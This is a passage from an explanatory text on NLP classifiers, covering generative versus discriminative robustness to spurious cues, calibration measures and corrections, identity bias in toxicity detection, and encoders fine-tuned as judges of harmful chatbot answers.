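In the matched comparison, the generative model scored about 26 points higher on the worst group and about 12 points lower on average. The second row rules out the explanation that learning to predict text simply gives a model better features. However, the left-to-right model that predicts only the label is a weak baseline. Compared with the encoder trained on balanced data, the generative model scored only 3.3 points higher on the worst group and about 10 points lower on average.

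Li and colleagues measured the size of each example's gradient during training to see whether the generative model kept learning from examples that fit the cue. Their minority group was toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient soon vanished, while the minority's started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the gradients were similar for both groups and rose slightly.

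This confirms the first half of the argument, that the training signal does not run out. It is weaker evidence for the second half, that the model learns from this signal what makes a comment toxic. As Li and colleagues note, a generative model can always make a particular text a little more probable, so its gradient would not vanish in any case. Much of that gradient may reflect spelling, grammar and topic rather than toxicity.

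### The Gaussian example

Li and colleagues also built a toy problem with labels of +1 and −1. The real feature is drawn from a bell curve centred on the label, with standard deviation σ. The cue is either +B or −B, where B is fixed, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The remaining features are noise.

The discriminative classifier was logistic regression, which has the same form as the final layer of a BERT classifier. The generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a multidimensional bell curve to each label's examples. With σ = 0.15, where the real feature is almost never wrong, LDA put almost no weight on the cue after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands.

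The formula for LDA shows why. If the features are independent within each label, a feature's weight is the difference between its averages for the two labels, divided by its variance within a label. For the real feature, this is 2/0.15², or about 89. The cue's averages are 0.8B and −0.8B and its variance is 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B². Multiplied by the cue's size, B, this contributes about 4.4 to the score, compared with 89 for a typical value of the real feature. B cancels out, so making the cue larger does not increase its influence in LDA, whereas it does in gradient descent.

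The advantage disappears when the real feature is noisier. With σ = 0.6, the real feature alone would still be right about 95% of the time, but its contribution falls to 5.6, while the cue's stays at 4.4. With unlimited data, LDA would classify about 63% of the exceptions correctly. The best possible classifier for the training distribution would get about 84% right, because a cue that is right nine times out of ten should add only ln 9, or 2.2, to the score. LDA gives the cue too much weight because it models a feature with two possible values as a bell curve. In Li and colleagues' experiment with σ = 0.6, LDA consistently did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary data and the exceptions.

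### The opposite result

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, an ICML workshop paper, that generative text classifiers were usually more vulnerable to shortcuts. They object to comparing LDA with logistic regression because LDA has an exact solution while logistic regression is solved step by step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training goal from that of the calculation method.

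They instead compared two small neural networks of the same depth and width, trained with the same procedure on similar artificial data. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters and the generative one had 18,440. The generative network, called MADE, predicts each feature in turn from the label and the earlier features. The discriminative network did better both overall and on the worst group at every training set size, and adding noise features reduced MADE to nearly random guessing. The discriminative model also did better in a comparison of two small transformers, the type of network behind both BERT and GPT-2.

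To test classifiers on real language, Kasa and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to rewrite SST-2 reviews in Gen Z slang or imitation Shakespeare without changing the sentiment. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean style. In the test set, they assigned styles at random. Worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2 and to about 27% for BERT.

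BERT's score is still far below the 50% expected from guessing, so both models fail here. The paper also reports overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure cannot come from a test set with equal numbers of examples in each combination of style and sentiment, because a group with zero accuracy would limit the total to 75%.

Style may be an especially dangerous cue for a generative classifier because it affects nearly every word. An ideal model would count the style only once, since after a few slang words, more slang is expected under either label. A weaker model may treat each additional slang word as new evidence of a positive review.

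On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues also tested models that learn to predict the text but give their answer in one step. One is a GPT-2 that predicts the label at the end of the text like any other next word. Another is a BERT-style model that fills in a blank where the label should be. The first figure in each cell is average accuracy and the second is worst-group accuracy.

| Model | 30 million parameters, from scratch | 120 million, from scratch | Pretrained |
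|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.7% / 43.3% | 91.9% / 42.2% | 93.0% / 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 89.7% / 27.1% | 90.0% / 36.7% | 88.3% / 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label predicted last | 91.6% / 52.9% | 92.1% / 54.0% | 92.5% / 40.6% |
| BERT-style, label in a blank | 92.3% / 48.3% | 92.1% / 44.2% | 92.5% / 50.0% |

The one-step models mostly did best on the worst group, although the pretrained GPT-2 version did slightly worse than BERT. Kasa and colleagues trained each language model with a single random seed, so small differences mean little. An even smaller version of the generative model, with 3.3 million parameters, scored 0% on the worst group, and its other scores exactly match those of a program that labels every comment non-toxic. The BERT-style model with a blank had the same scores at that size, so this failure is weak evidence against generative classification.

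### Why the studies disagree

The two papers report opposite results on CivilComments. Both studies trained left-to-right models from scratch, once with the label first and once with the label last. Li and colleagues got worst-group accuracies of 61.4% with the label first and 35.4% with it last. Kasa and colleagues got 27.1% with the label first and 52.9% with it last using the smaller of the two sizes shown above, and 36.7% and 54.0% using the larger. Neither pretraining nor the difference between BERT and GPT-2 can explain this reversal.

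In Kasa and colleagues' test data, 88.6% of comments are non-toxic. If the proportion was similar in Li and colleagues' data, their generative model, with an average accuracy of 79.8%, was less accurate than a program that never flags anything, and it must have wrongly flagged many harmless comments. Flagging more comments also catches more toxic ones, which raises worst-group accuracy if the worst group consists of toxic comments. Some of the model's 61.4% worst-group accuracy may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging rather than a better ability to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

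Each team's method of choosing its final models would have pushed the results in this direction. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which weights toxic and non-toxic comments equally, while Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives the most weight to the common label.

Whether the classifier accounts for label frequency may also matter. In the main text, Li and colleagues describe choosing the label under which the comment is most probable, which leaves out the label's frequency, p(label), but the algorithm in their appendix includes it. Since 88.6% of comments are non-toxic, p(label) is almost 8 times as high for "non-toxic" as for "toxic". A comment whose wording is four times as probable among toxic comments would therefore be classified as toxic without p(label) but as non-toxic with it.

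An ordinary discriminative classifier can also trade average accuracy for worst-group accuracy. Bayat and colleagues report one with 83.1% accuracy on average and 69.5% on the worst group of CivilComments, both higher than the scores of Li and colleagues' generative model. Bayat and colleagues chose their classifier using validation data with group labels, which Li and colleagues deliberately avoided, and the two studies may not define the groups in the same way. Still, a fair test would have to compare generative and discriminative classifiers at the same false-alarm rate, which neither study did.

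The results of the toy experiments depend a lot on the models used. Kasa and colleagues are right that LDA and logistic regression differ in more than their training objectives. But their own MADE network models each feature with a single bell curve, although the cue in their data forms two clusters within each label. This mismatch may partly explain why MADE failed, and a more flexible generative model might do better.

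Li and colleagues found that a generative classifier does better only under some conditions. They compared LDA, which is generative, with logistic regression while varying the size of the cue, the amount of noise and the reliability of the real feature. With little noise, logistic regression did better on both ordinary data and exceptions. With a lot of noise, LDA did better on both, because logistic regression used the noise to memorise its 32 training examples. With a moderate amount of noise, logistic regression did better on ordinary data and LDA did better on exceptions, and Li and colleagues place CivilComments in this range. LDA relied more on the cue as the real feature became less reliable.

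Kasa and colleagues' main toy experiment had only two noise features, so according to these maps the discriminative model should win. The maps don't explain everything, since MADE did worse with more noise and hardly improved when the real feature was more reliable. Annotators also disagree in their judgements of toxicity, so the real feature in CivilComments is probably far less reliable than the one that gave LDA its clearest win.

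Li and colleagues trained their text classifiers from scratch to keep the comparison fair. Most developers instead start from a pretrained encoder, which can learn more from rare counterexamples. Among the pretrained models Kasa and colleagues tested, BERT beat the generative GPT-2 by 4.7 points on average and by 12 points on the worst group.

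## How confident are classifiers when they are wrong?

A wrong label does less harm if the classifier gives it a low probability, because the owner can send uncertain cases to a person. This only works if wrong answers tend to get lower probabilities than right ones. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 of every 100 answers given with 70% confidence are right.

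### Expected calibration error

Nobody can check calibration on a single text, since one answer is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins by confidence, usually 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

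Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin *b* and n is the total. Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 texts and its predictions fall into three bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 |
| 98% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 8 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5 percentage points. The classifier is underconfident in the first row and overconfident in the other two, but the formula uses only the size of each gap. Overall, average confidence is 85% and accuracy is 81.5%, a difference of only 3.5 points.

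A useless classifier can have a low ECE. In Kasa and colleagues' test data from CivilComments, 88.6% of comments are non-toxic, so a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic with 88.6% confidence has an ECE of zero. Partly to avoid giving such classifiers good scores, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, relies mainly on other measures, such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the bins.

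Errors can also cancel out within a bin, especially when a text can have many labels. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that is overconfident about one medical code and underconfident about another. Pooling the predictions can make both look calibrated. Henning and colleagues instead bin each code separately, and they separate the notes to which the classifier assigns the code from the rest because easy "no" answers would otherwise dominate the result.

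### Why confidence grows in training

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, because softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. In the earlier example about the guitarist, the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction were 2, 0 and −1. Multiplying all three by the same number leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the loss:

| Scores | Probability of entailment | Loss if entailment is correct |
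|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −1 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 4, 0, −2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 6, 0, −3 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

A classifier can raise its confidence by doubling or tripling the weights in its last layer. If it already labels every training example correctly, larger weights lower the loss on all of them. Training therefore keeps pushing the weights up, though more weakly as confidence rises.

Larger weights also make the classifier more confident in its mistakes on new texts. Suppose it wrongly answers "entailment" with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives a confidence of 0.51. If larger weights triple all the scores, the answer stays the same but the confidence rises to 0.79.

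Mistakes on the training data would limit this growth, because larger scores raise the loss on examples the classifier gets wrong. But a fine-tuned encoder can memorise its exceptions, as in the example of the 100 film reviews. Its confidence on the training data can then approach 100%, regardless of its accuracy on new texts.

Less training data widens the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on full training sets and a tenth of each. On SST-2, expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.1 points with all the data and 7.4 with a tenth, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 91.2%. On newsgroup posts covering 20 topics, ECE was 9.5 points even with all the data, so calibration can be poor without any distribution shift.

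A classifier can also be highly confident about an unfamiliar text. Suppose an accurate model of toxic comments gives an odd text a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and an accurate model of harmless comments gives it 10⁻⁴³. The text is extremely unlikely either way, but if both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule makes "toxic" 99.9% likely. A label's probability only reflects how that label compares with the others, so it doesn't show how rare the text is.

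A fine-tuned classifier can be very confident in a wrong label for a text unlike any in its training data, because its last layer is linear. The difference between two labels' scores grows as the text's vector moves away from the boundary between the labels, so a vector far from the boundary can get very high confidence even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

### BERT and RoBERTa on unfamiliar data

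Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on three tasks. They tested each model on held-out data from the same source and on a different data set for the same task:

- **NLI:** they trained on SNLI and also tested on MNLI.
- **Paraphrases:** they trained on pairs of questions from Quora and also tested on pairs of tweets, which count as paraphrases if they share a link.
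- **Common sense:** they trained on SWAG, where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations, and also tested on HellaSWAG, a harder version designed to exploit statistical biases in pretrained models.

For comparison, they trained DA and ESIM, two older networks without BERT-style pretraining that McCoy and colleagues also tested on HANS. The table gives accuracy and then ECE in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

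| Model | SNLI | MNLI | Quora | Twitter | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 84.6% / 1.0 | 57.1% / 8.8 | 85.9% / 3.4 | 83.4% / 9.8 | 46.8% / 6.0 | 32.5% / 40.4 |
| ESIM | 88.3% / 1.3 | 60.9% / 12.8 | 87.8% / 3.7 | 84.0% / 8.4 | 52.1% / 7.0 | 32.1% / 19.6 |
| BERT | 90.0% / 2.5 | 73.5% / 7.0 | 90.3% / 2.7 | 87.6% / 8.5 | 79.4% / 2.5 | 34.5% / 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.2% / 1.9 | 78.8% / 3.6 | 91.1% / 2.3 | 86.7% / 9.6 | 82.5% / 1.8 | 41.7% / 11.9 |

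BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated on familiar data, with ECEs below 3 points, but less well calibrated on all three unfamiliar sets. They were often better calibrated than the older networks, most clearly on HellaSWAG, but DA had the lowest ECE on SNLI and ESIM had the lowest on Twitter.

These averages do not fit a classifier that is nearly certain of its mistakes. On HellaSWAG, BERT was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was about 47%, which is too high but far from certainty. On MNLI, the same calculation gives an average confidence of about 81% for an accuracy of 73.5%.

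A classifier's probabilities can become less reliable even when its accuracy drops only slightly. BERT's accuracy was less than 3 points lower on Twitter than on Quora, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was three times as high.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Desai and Durrett also tested two simple corrections. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before softmax:

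p(label *i* | text) = exp(score *i* / T) / Σ exp(score *j* / T)

With T = 2, the guitarist example's scores of 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 0 and −0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The developer chooses T by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. The classifier gets some of these examples wrong, so very large scores no longer give the lowest loss.

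During training, label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct label from 1 to a value such as 0.9, with 0.05 for each of two other labels. The loss is then lowest when the correct label's score is ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, above the others. Pushing the scores further apart would raise the loss.

The table shows ECE in points. Desai and Durrett chose each temperature using only familiar data.

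| Model and method | SNLI | MNLI | Quora | Twitter | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training | 2.5 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| BERT, temperature scaling | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 12.8 |
| BERT, label smoothing | 7.1 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa, standard training | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| RoBERTa, temperature scaling | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
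| RoBERTa, label smoothing | 6.4 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 2.1 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE to about 1 point on familiar data and roughly halved it on MNLI, but it did little on Twitter and almost nothing on HellaSWAG. It helped more when the new dataset needed a temperature close to that of the familiar one. For BERT, the best T was 1.20 on SNLI and 1.41 on MNLI, so a value chosen on one nearly suited the other. But the best T was 3.61 on HellaSWAG and only 0.99 on SWAG, so a developer with only SWAG data would conclude that BERT needed no correction.

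Label smoothing did the opposite, raising ECE on familiar data and usually lowering it on unfamiliar data. It probably made the models underconfident on familiar texts, where they were already well calibrated. Lower confidence helped on HellaSWAG because the models made so many mistakes there. This does not mean the smoothed models could recognise unfamiliar texts.

### Encoders before and after fine-tuning

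Pretraining also uses cross-entropy, but a pretrained encoder's probabilities are fairly reliable. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) measured RoBERTa-base's calibration when predicting hidden tokens. With 15% of tokens hidden, as in pretraining, its ECE was 3.0 points on SNLI, 2.7 on MNLI and 7.5 on tweets. With half the tokens hidden, these rose only to 5.8, 5.7 and 10.1.

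He et al. fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases among Quora questions. Throughout training, the model's average confidence rose on Quora questions, on tweets and on Wikipedia text unrelated to the task. It was highest on the Wikipedia text, where it reached nearly 100% after three passes through the training data. He et al. report that neither temperature scaling nor stopping training early fixed this overconfidence.

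He and colleagues attribute poor calibration to catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites what the encoder learned in pretraining. Two-dimensional maps of the encoder's vectors are consistent with this explanation: Quora questions, tweets and Wikipedia text were much harder to tell apart after fine-tuning. Such maps can distort distances, so an experiment that changed the training is better evidence. During fine-tuning, they had RoBERTa continue to fill in blanks in Wikipedia text and match the pretrained model's probabilities for those blanks. Its expected calibration error on tweets fell from 10.1 to 1.3 points, with almost no change in accuracy.

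Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation. Freezing the original weights and training small added modules called adapters should also protect what the encoder learned, but this barely changed the ECE on tweets (9.8 points). The two tasks also differ in how easy they are to memorise. RoBERTa cannot memorise every missing word in its huge pretraining collection, so it keeps making mistakes that limit its confidence, but it can learn a few hundred thousand labelled pairs almost perfectly.

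### Measurements from 2026

A confidence correction fitted on familiar data may not work on data from a new source. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) tested encoders that label the emotion in a text. With a temperature chosen on familiar data, two encoders had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 10 and 12 points on data from elsewhere. Recalibrating on texts from the new source brought the encoders' average to about 6 points, but someone has to label those texts first.

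Calibration is also poor when people disagree about the correct label. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements for each of its ambiguous SNLI and MNLI pairs. With the majority's answer counted as correct, BERT-base had an ECE of 10.8 points on the SNLI pairs and 20.4 on the MNLI pairs after ordinary temperature scaling.

The models Dogah tested on NLI needed temperatures roughly two to three and a half times as high to match the spread of human answers. The exact figures may not hold for fully trained classifiers, because Dogah trained the models briefly, on only 10,000 examples, and BERT-large did much worse on the SNLI pairs than a far smaller model. But the problem does not depend on training time. If half of readers choose "neutral" and half choose "entailment", 95% confidence in either label is misleading even when it matches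 the majority.

Calibration can also change when labels become more or less common. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that sends customers' messages to a person whenever its classifier is less than 90% confident. After an outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten, and the threshold may no longer work as planned. They simulated such changes by resampling test sets. The average rise in ECE over 2,000 simulated changes was within about one point for a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Jev, a commercial classifier that needs no task-specific training.

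Few studies report confidence on diagnostic sets such as HANS. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports it for Laya, a model built on ModernBERT. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning instead of ordinary fine-tuning, so its results are only a rough guide to how standard classifiers behave.

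| Laya, 300 pairs from each set | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.0% | 5.2 |
| HANS | 73.7% | 17.8 |

Laya labelled every entailed HANS pair correctly, but only 47% of the non-entailed ones. It did well on the lexical overlap and subsequence heuristics. Its main weakness was the constituent heuristic, where it rejected only 16% of false entailments. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on HANS was about 91%. More than half of Delaunay's HANS pairs test the constituent heuristic, so these totals are not comparable with scores on the full test.

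Temperature scaling only reduced the ECE to 9.8 points, even with labelled HANS pairs to choose the temperature. Platt scaling reduced it to 5.0. Unlike temperature scaling, it can also shift the scores in favour of one label, which can offset Laya's bias towards "entailment". Larger models built on text generators had ECEs of 2.5 to 8.7 points on the same pairs without any correction.

Delaunay also found that the number a program reports as "confidence" may not be the probability of the chosen label. When a model gave the top one of three possible answers a probability of 0.896, one version of Ollama, a program for running models locally, would report a confidence of 0.632, and a later version would report 0.844. Anyone who set a confidence threshold with the old version would have to set it again after upgrading.

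### A calibrated shortcut

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still use only a spurious cue. Suppose it labels film reviews only by the director's name, which matches the correct label 90% of the time, and always reports 90% confidence. Its ECE is zero. The table shows what happens if the name becomes less reliable while the classifier stays the same.

| How often the name matches the label | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE (points) |
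|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 80 |

Even in the top row, the classifier is 90% confident in every mistake. ECE does not show this because the classifier's slight underconfidence on the many reviews where the name gives the right answer exactly offsets its overconfidence on the rest. Measuring calibration separately on reviews where the name is misleading would reveal the problem, but, as with worst-group accuracy, someone would have to suspect the name first.

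Temperature scaling would not help. On data like the top row's, the best temperature is 1, which leaves the confidence unchanged. On data like the bottom row's, even a very high temperature could only lower the confidence to 50%, the minimum with two labels, which would still leave an ECE of 40 points.

Similarly, the overlap rule in MNLI is right on 89% of the training pairs it covers, so a model that followed it with 89% confidence would be calibrated on those pairs. On HANS, where the rule is right half the time, the same model would have an ECE of 39 points. Laya's ECE is lower, at 17.8 points, as one would expect from a model that follows the heuristics only some of the time.

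Decomposable attention (DA) was the best-calibrated model that Desai and Durrett tested on SNLI, with an ECE of 1.0. But DA ignores word order, and the version that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI misclassified almost all of the non-entailed HANS pairs.

Delaunay found another example in a test with 300 invented emergency-room notes, a third of which described patients who needed immediate resuscitation. When asked whether each patient needed immediate care, Laya had an ECE of 2.5 points, the lowest of the six models compared. But it answered "no" for 85% of the notes and missed two thirds of the emergencies.

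Training a classifier to be less confident does not necessarily remove a shortcut either. Focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct label. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, so training does little to raise p further. Henning and colleagues found that encoders fine-tuned with focal loss had the best accuracy and calibration in their tests on news topics and medical codes.

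*Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) applied the same loss to BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS. The table shows accuracy on lexical overlap.

| γ | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 99.1% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 90.9% | 23.9% |
| 10 | 15.2% | 90.5% |

Moderate values of γ helped a little, but BERT still accepted most false entailments. At γ = 10, it mostly answered "non-entailment" regardless of the correct answer.

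### *The Reliability Paradox*

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) make the stronger claim that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART on eight classification tasks. For each prediction, they used a gradient-based method to find the three tokens that contributed most. They called the prediction shortcut-cued if these tokens were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data.

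By this measure, 97.2% of BERT's predictions on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, were shortcut-cued, although its ECE was only 1 point. Some of its cues did lead to errors. In one of the paper's examples, a model classified a story about American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news.

But the measure also counts words that ought to affect the answer. Bihani and Rayz's examples of shortcuts include "awesome" in a favourable review and the swimmer Michael Phelps in a sports story. They accept that some such words can be genuine cues, but their totals do not separate these from spurious ones. A classifier that read every story properly would probably still score high. The method also does not check whether the prediction would change without the word. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed sentiment words from film reviews but kept the sentiment, BERT's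 predictions hardly changed.

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz report ECEs of 44 to 47 points on SST-2 for all five models, which is hard to believe because their other figures imply F1 scores of about 90% to 95%. Overconfidence cannot explain such large errors, since a classifier that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 points on average, even if it is always certain. For DeBERTa to reach 47 points, its confidence in its correct answers would have to average about 56% or less, close to the minimum of 50%. Bihani and Rayz took some of their training settings from Kim and colleagues, who found an ECE of 4.1 points for RoBERTa on SST-2, compared with 45 in *The Reliability Paradox*.

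A mistake in the calculation could produce numbers like these. If the calculation always used the probability of "positive" as the confidence, a correct and nearly certain "negative" would count as having almost no confidence. With two equally common labels, an accurate and confident classifier would then appear to have an ECE of nearly 50 points. This is a guess, but it would also explain why ECE was 11 to 48 points on the four tasks with two labels and no more than 11 on the others, apart from one result of 39 points.

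The comparison between models is also weak. Bihani and Rayz write that BERT and RoBERTa rely on more shortcuts than DeBERTa and BART, but averaged over the eight tasks in their results, the share of shortcut-cued predictions was 80.4% for RoBERTa and 82.8% for DeBERTa. Their formula for ECE also penalises correct but underconfident predictions, although they state that it does not. For example, a bin with 60% confidence and 90% accuracy has a gap of 30 points.

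As Bihani and Rayz argue, and the example of the director's name demonstrates, a low ECE does not show that a classifier follows a sound rule. Their evidence does not show that better calibration goes with more shortcuts, and results for BERT and RoBERTa suggest the opposite for NLI. RoBERTa was better calibrated than BERT on SNLI and MNLI in Desai and Durrett's tests, and it did far better than BERT on false entailments with high lexical overlap in Ravuru and Srivastava's HANS test.

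## What happens when classifiers moderate speech or rate chatbot answers?

News sites and social networks use toxicity classifiers to decide which comments to hide, so a shortcut in such a classifier can silence people who insulted nobody. The best-known shortcut is treating words for groups of people as signs of abuse. Abusive comments often attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, and a classifier can lower its loss by relying on them.

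### Identity and dialect

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues reported that early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless statements containing words like "gay". A year later, Sap and colleagues found that annotators had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets in widely used datasets, and that classifiers trained on those labels did the same.

Bias against a dialect is harder to test for than bias against mentions of a group. A harmless comment that mentions Muslims is usually labeled correctly, so a test set can expose a classifier that flags it. But if annotators misread a dialect, the test labels include their mistakes, and a classifier that repeats those mistakes is scored as correct.

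### CivilComments in 2026

Standard fine-tuning still produces the identity shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the CivilComments test data into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. BERT-base classified 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59.0% of those in its worst group. RoBERTa-base scored 55.7% on its worst group, although it does far better than BERT on HANS.

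On MNLI, RoBERTa did not depend on three of the cues that BERT depended on, but on CivilComments it depended on every cue about as strongly as BERT did. RoBERTa's probability of "toxic" fell by 43 points when GPT-4o removed words about religion and by 48 points when it removed words about sexual orientation. Both drops are within two points of BERT's.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining helps models avoid the word-overlap shortcut but does not stop them from associating mentions of identity with toxicity. This is plausible because HANS, the word-overlap test, mostly requires grammar, which a model can learn from ordinary text, whereas a model probably has to learn from the labelled comments that mentioning a group is not an insult. Ravuru and Srivastava also suggest that a better-pretrained model may learn the identity shortcut more strongly, but a gap of 3.3 points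 between two models is too little evidence for that.

A developer could easily overlook these cues. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by how strongly they were associated with the toxic label, the top ten were all insults. GPT-4o proposed patterns, which can group many words, and these covered six of the eight identities, all except "male" and "female".

A low worst-group score can mean that a classifier flags harmless comments or that it misses abusive ones. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the worst group was harmless comments that mention Black people. The classifier labelled 56% of them toxic, and 40% of harmless comments that mention Muslims.

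Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured both the errors and the confidence of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning it on 160,000 comments from the same source. The model got only 5.4% of test comments wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.3 points. The table shows its results on comments that mention an identity.

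| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Error rate compared with comments that mention none (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,217 | – | 1.0 |
| White | 276 | +19.9 | 8.7 |
| Black | 146 | +16.7 | 9.5 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | +16.5 | 9.6 |
| Jewish | 83 | +11.6 | 14.4 |
| Muslim | 247 | +9.3 | 7.1 |
| Male | 506 | +5.1 | 4.3 |
| Christian | 474 | +3.8 | 4.2 |
| Female | 566 | +3.6 | 3.9 |

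The errors tend to go in the direction expected from the shortcut, though comments about identity may also be harder to judge. Surana paired toxic comments that mention no identity with harmless comments that mention Black people. The toxic comment got the higher score in 76% of pairs, compared with 94% when the pairs came from the whole test set.

The calibration figures are less reliable. Surana sorted each group's predictions into 15 bins, and with only 83 comments in a group, chance alone produces large gaps between confidence and accuracy. ECE almost always rises as the groups get smaller, so sample size probably explains part of the increase, though it does not bias error rates in this way.

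DistilBERT's false alarms rarely had high toxicity probabilities. It gave harmless comments that mention white people an average probability of 21%, but only 0.5% of them scored above 90%. A site that removed only comments scoring above 90% would avoid most of these mistakes but leave more abuse online.

### Encoders as safety judges

Classifiers also screen the answers of chat models. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, fine-tuned two encoders from the ModernBERT family, both called Ettin, to decide whether an answer is harmful. The training data were 563,216 question-answer pairs from 16 chat models. Each answer's label was the majority verdict of seven existing judges. Five were chat models with grading instructions, and two were versions of LlamaGuard, a text generator that Meta fine-tuned for safety.

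The judges often disagreed. Jeon and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the judges' agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The seven judges had a kappa of 0.232, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. If two judges would agree on 60% of answers by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.232 means they agree on about 69%. A two-judge version of kappa was only 0.033 for the Claude-based judge and one called StrongReject. An encoder trained on the majority's verdicts therefore learns a mix of quite different ideas of harm.

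Jeon and colleagues then tested the encoders and the judges on 42,899 answers to prompts from two benchmarks held out of training.

| Judge | F1 | Share of its warnings that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 0.547 | 48% |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 0.449 | 70% |
| LlamaGuard 4, 12 billion parameters | 0.385 | 56% |
| Claude-based judge | 0.319 | 81% |
| StrongReject | 0.289 | 83% |

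The smaller encoder beat several judges many times its size and was 187 times as fast as LlamaGuard 4. Three other judges had higher F1 scores, from 0.615 to 0.767. Two of them may have benefited from following the protocols of AILuminate and JailbreakBench, the benchmarks that supplied the test prompts.

Still, nearly half of the smaller encoder's warnings were false alarms. The published figures imply that fewer than 5% of the test examples counted as harmful, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right more than 95% of the time, about as often as the encoder.

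Jeon and colleagues took their test labels from the two benchmarks, where the labels describe the question rather than the answer. So if a chat model refuses a harmful request, a judge that correctly calls the refusal safe can be marked wrong.

On a subset where the judges strongly agreed, the larger encoder's F1 rose to about 0.9. Jeon and colleagues infer that noisy labels limit the encoders more than their design does. But the subset excludes disputed answers, which are probably the hardest, and counts an answer as harmful only if the judges themselves had flagged it. The Claude-based judge's score also rose on this subset, from 0.319 to 0.999, so the encoder's higher score is weak evidence about its own ability.

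### Can a classifier learn to please?

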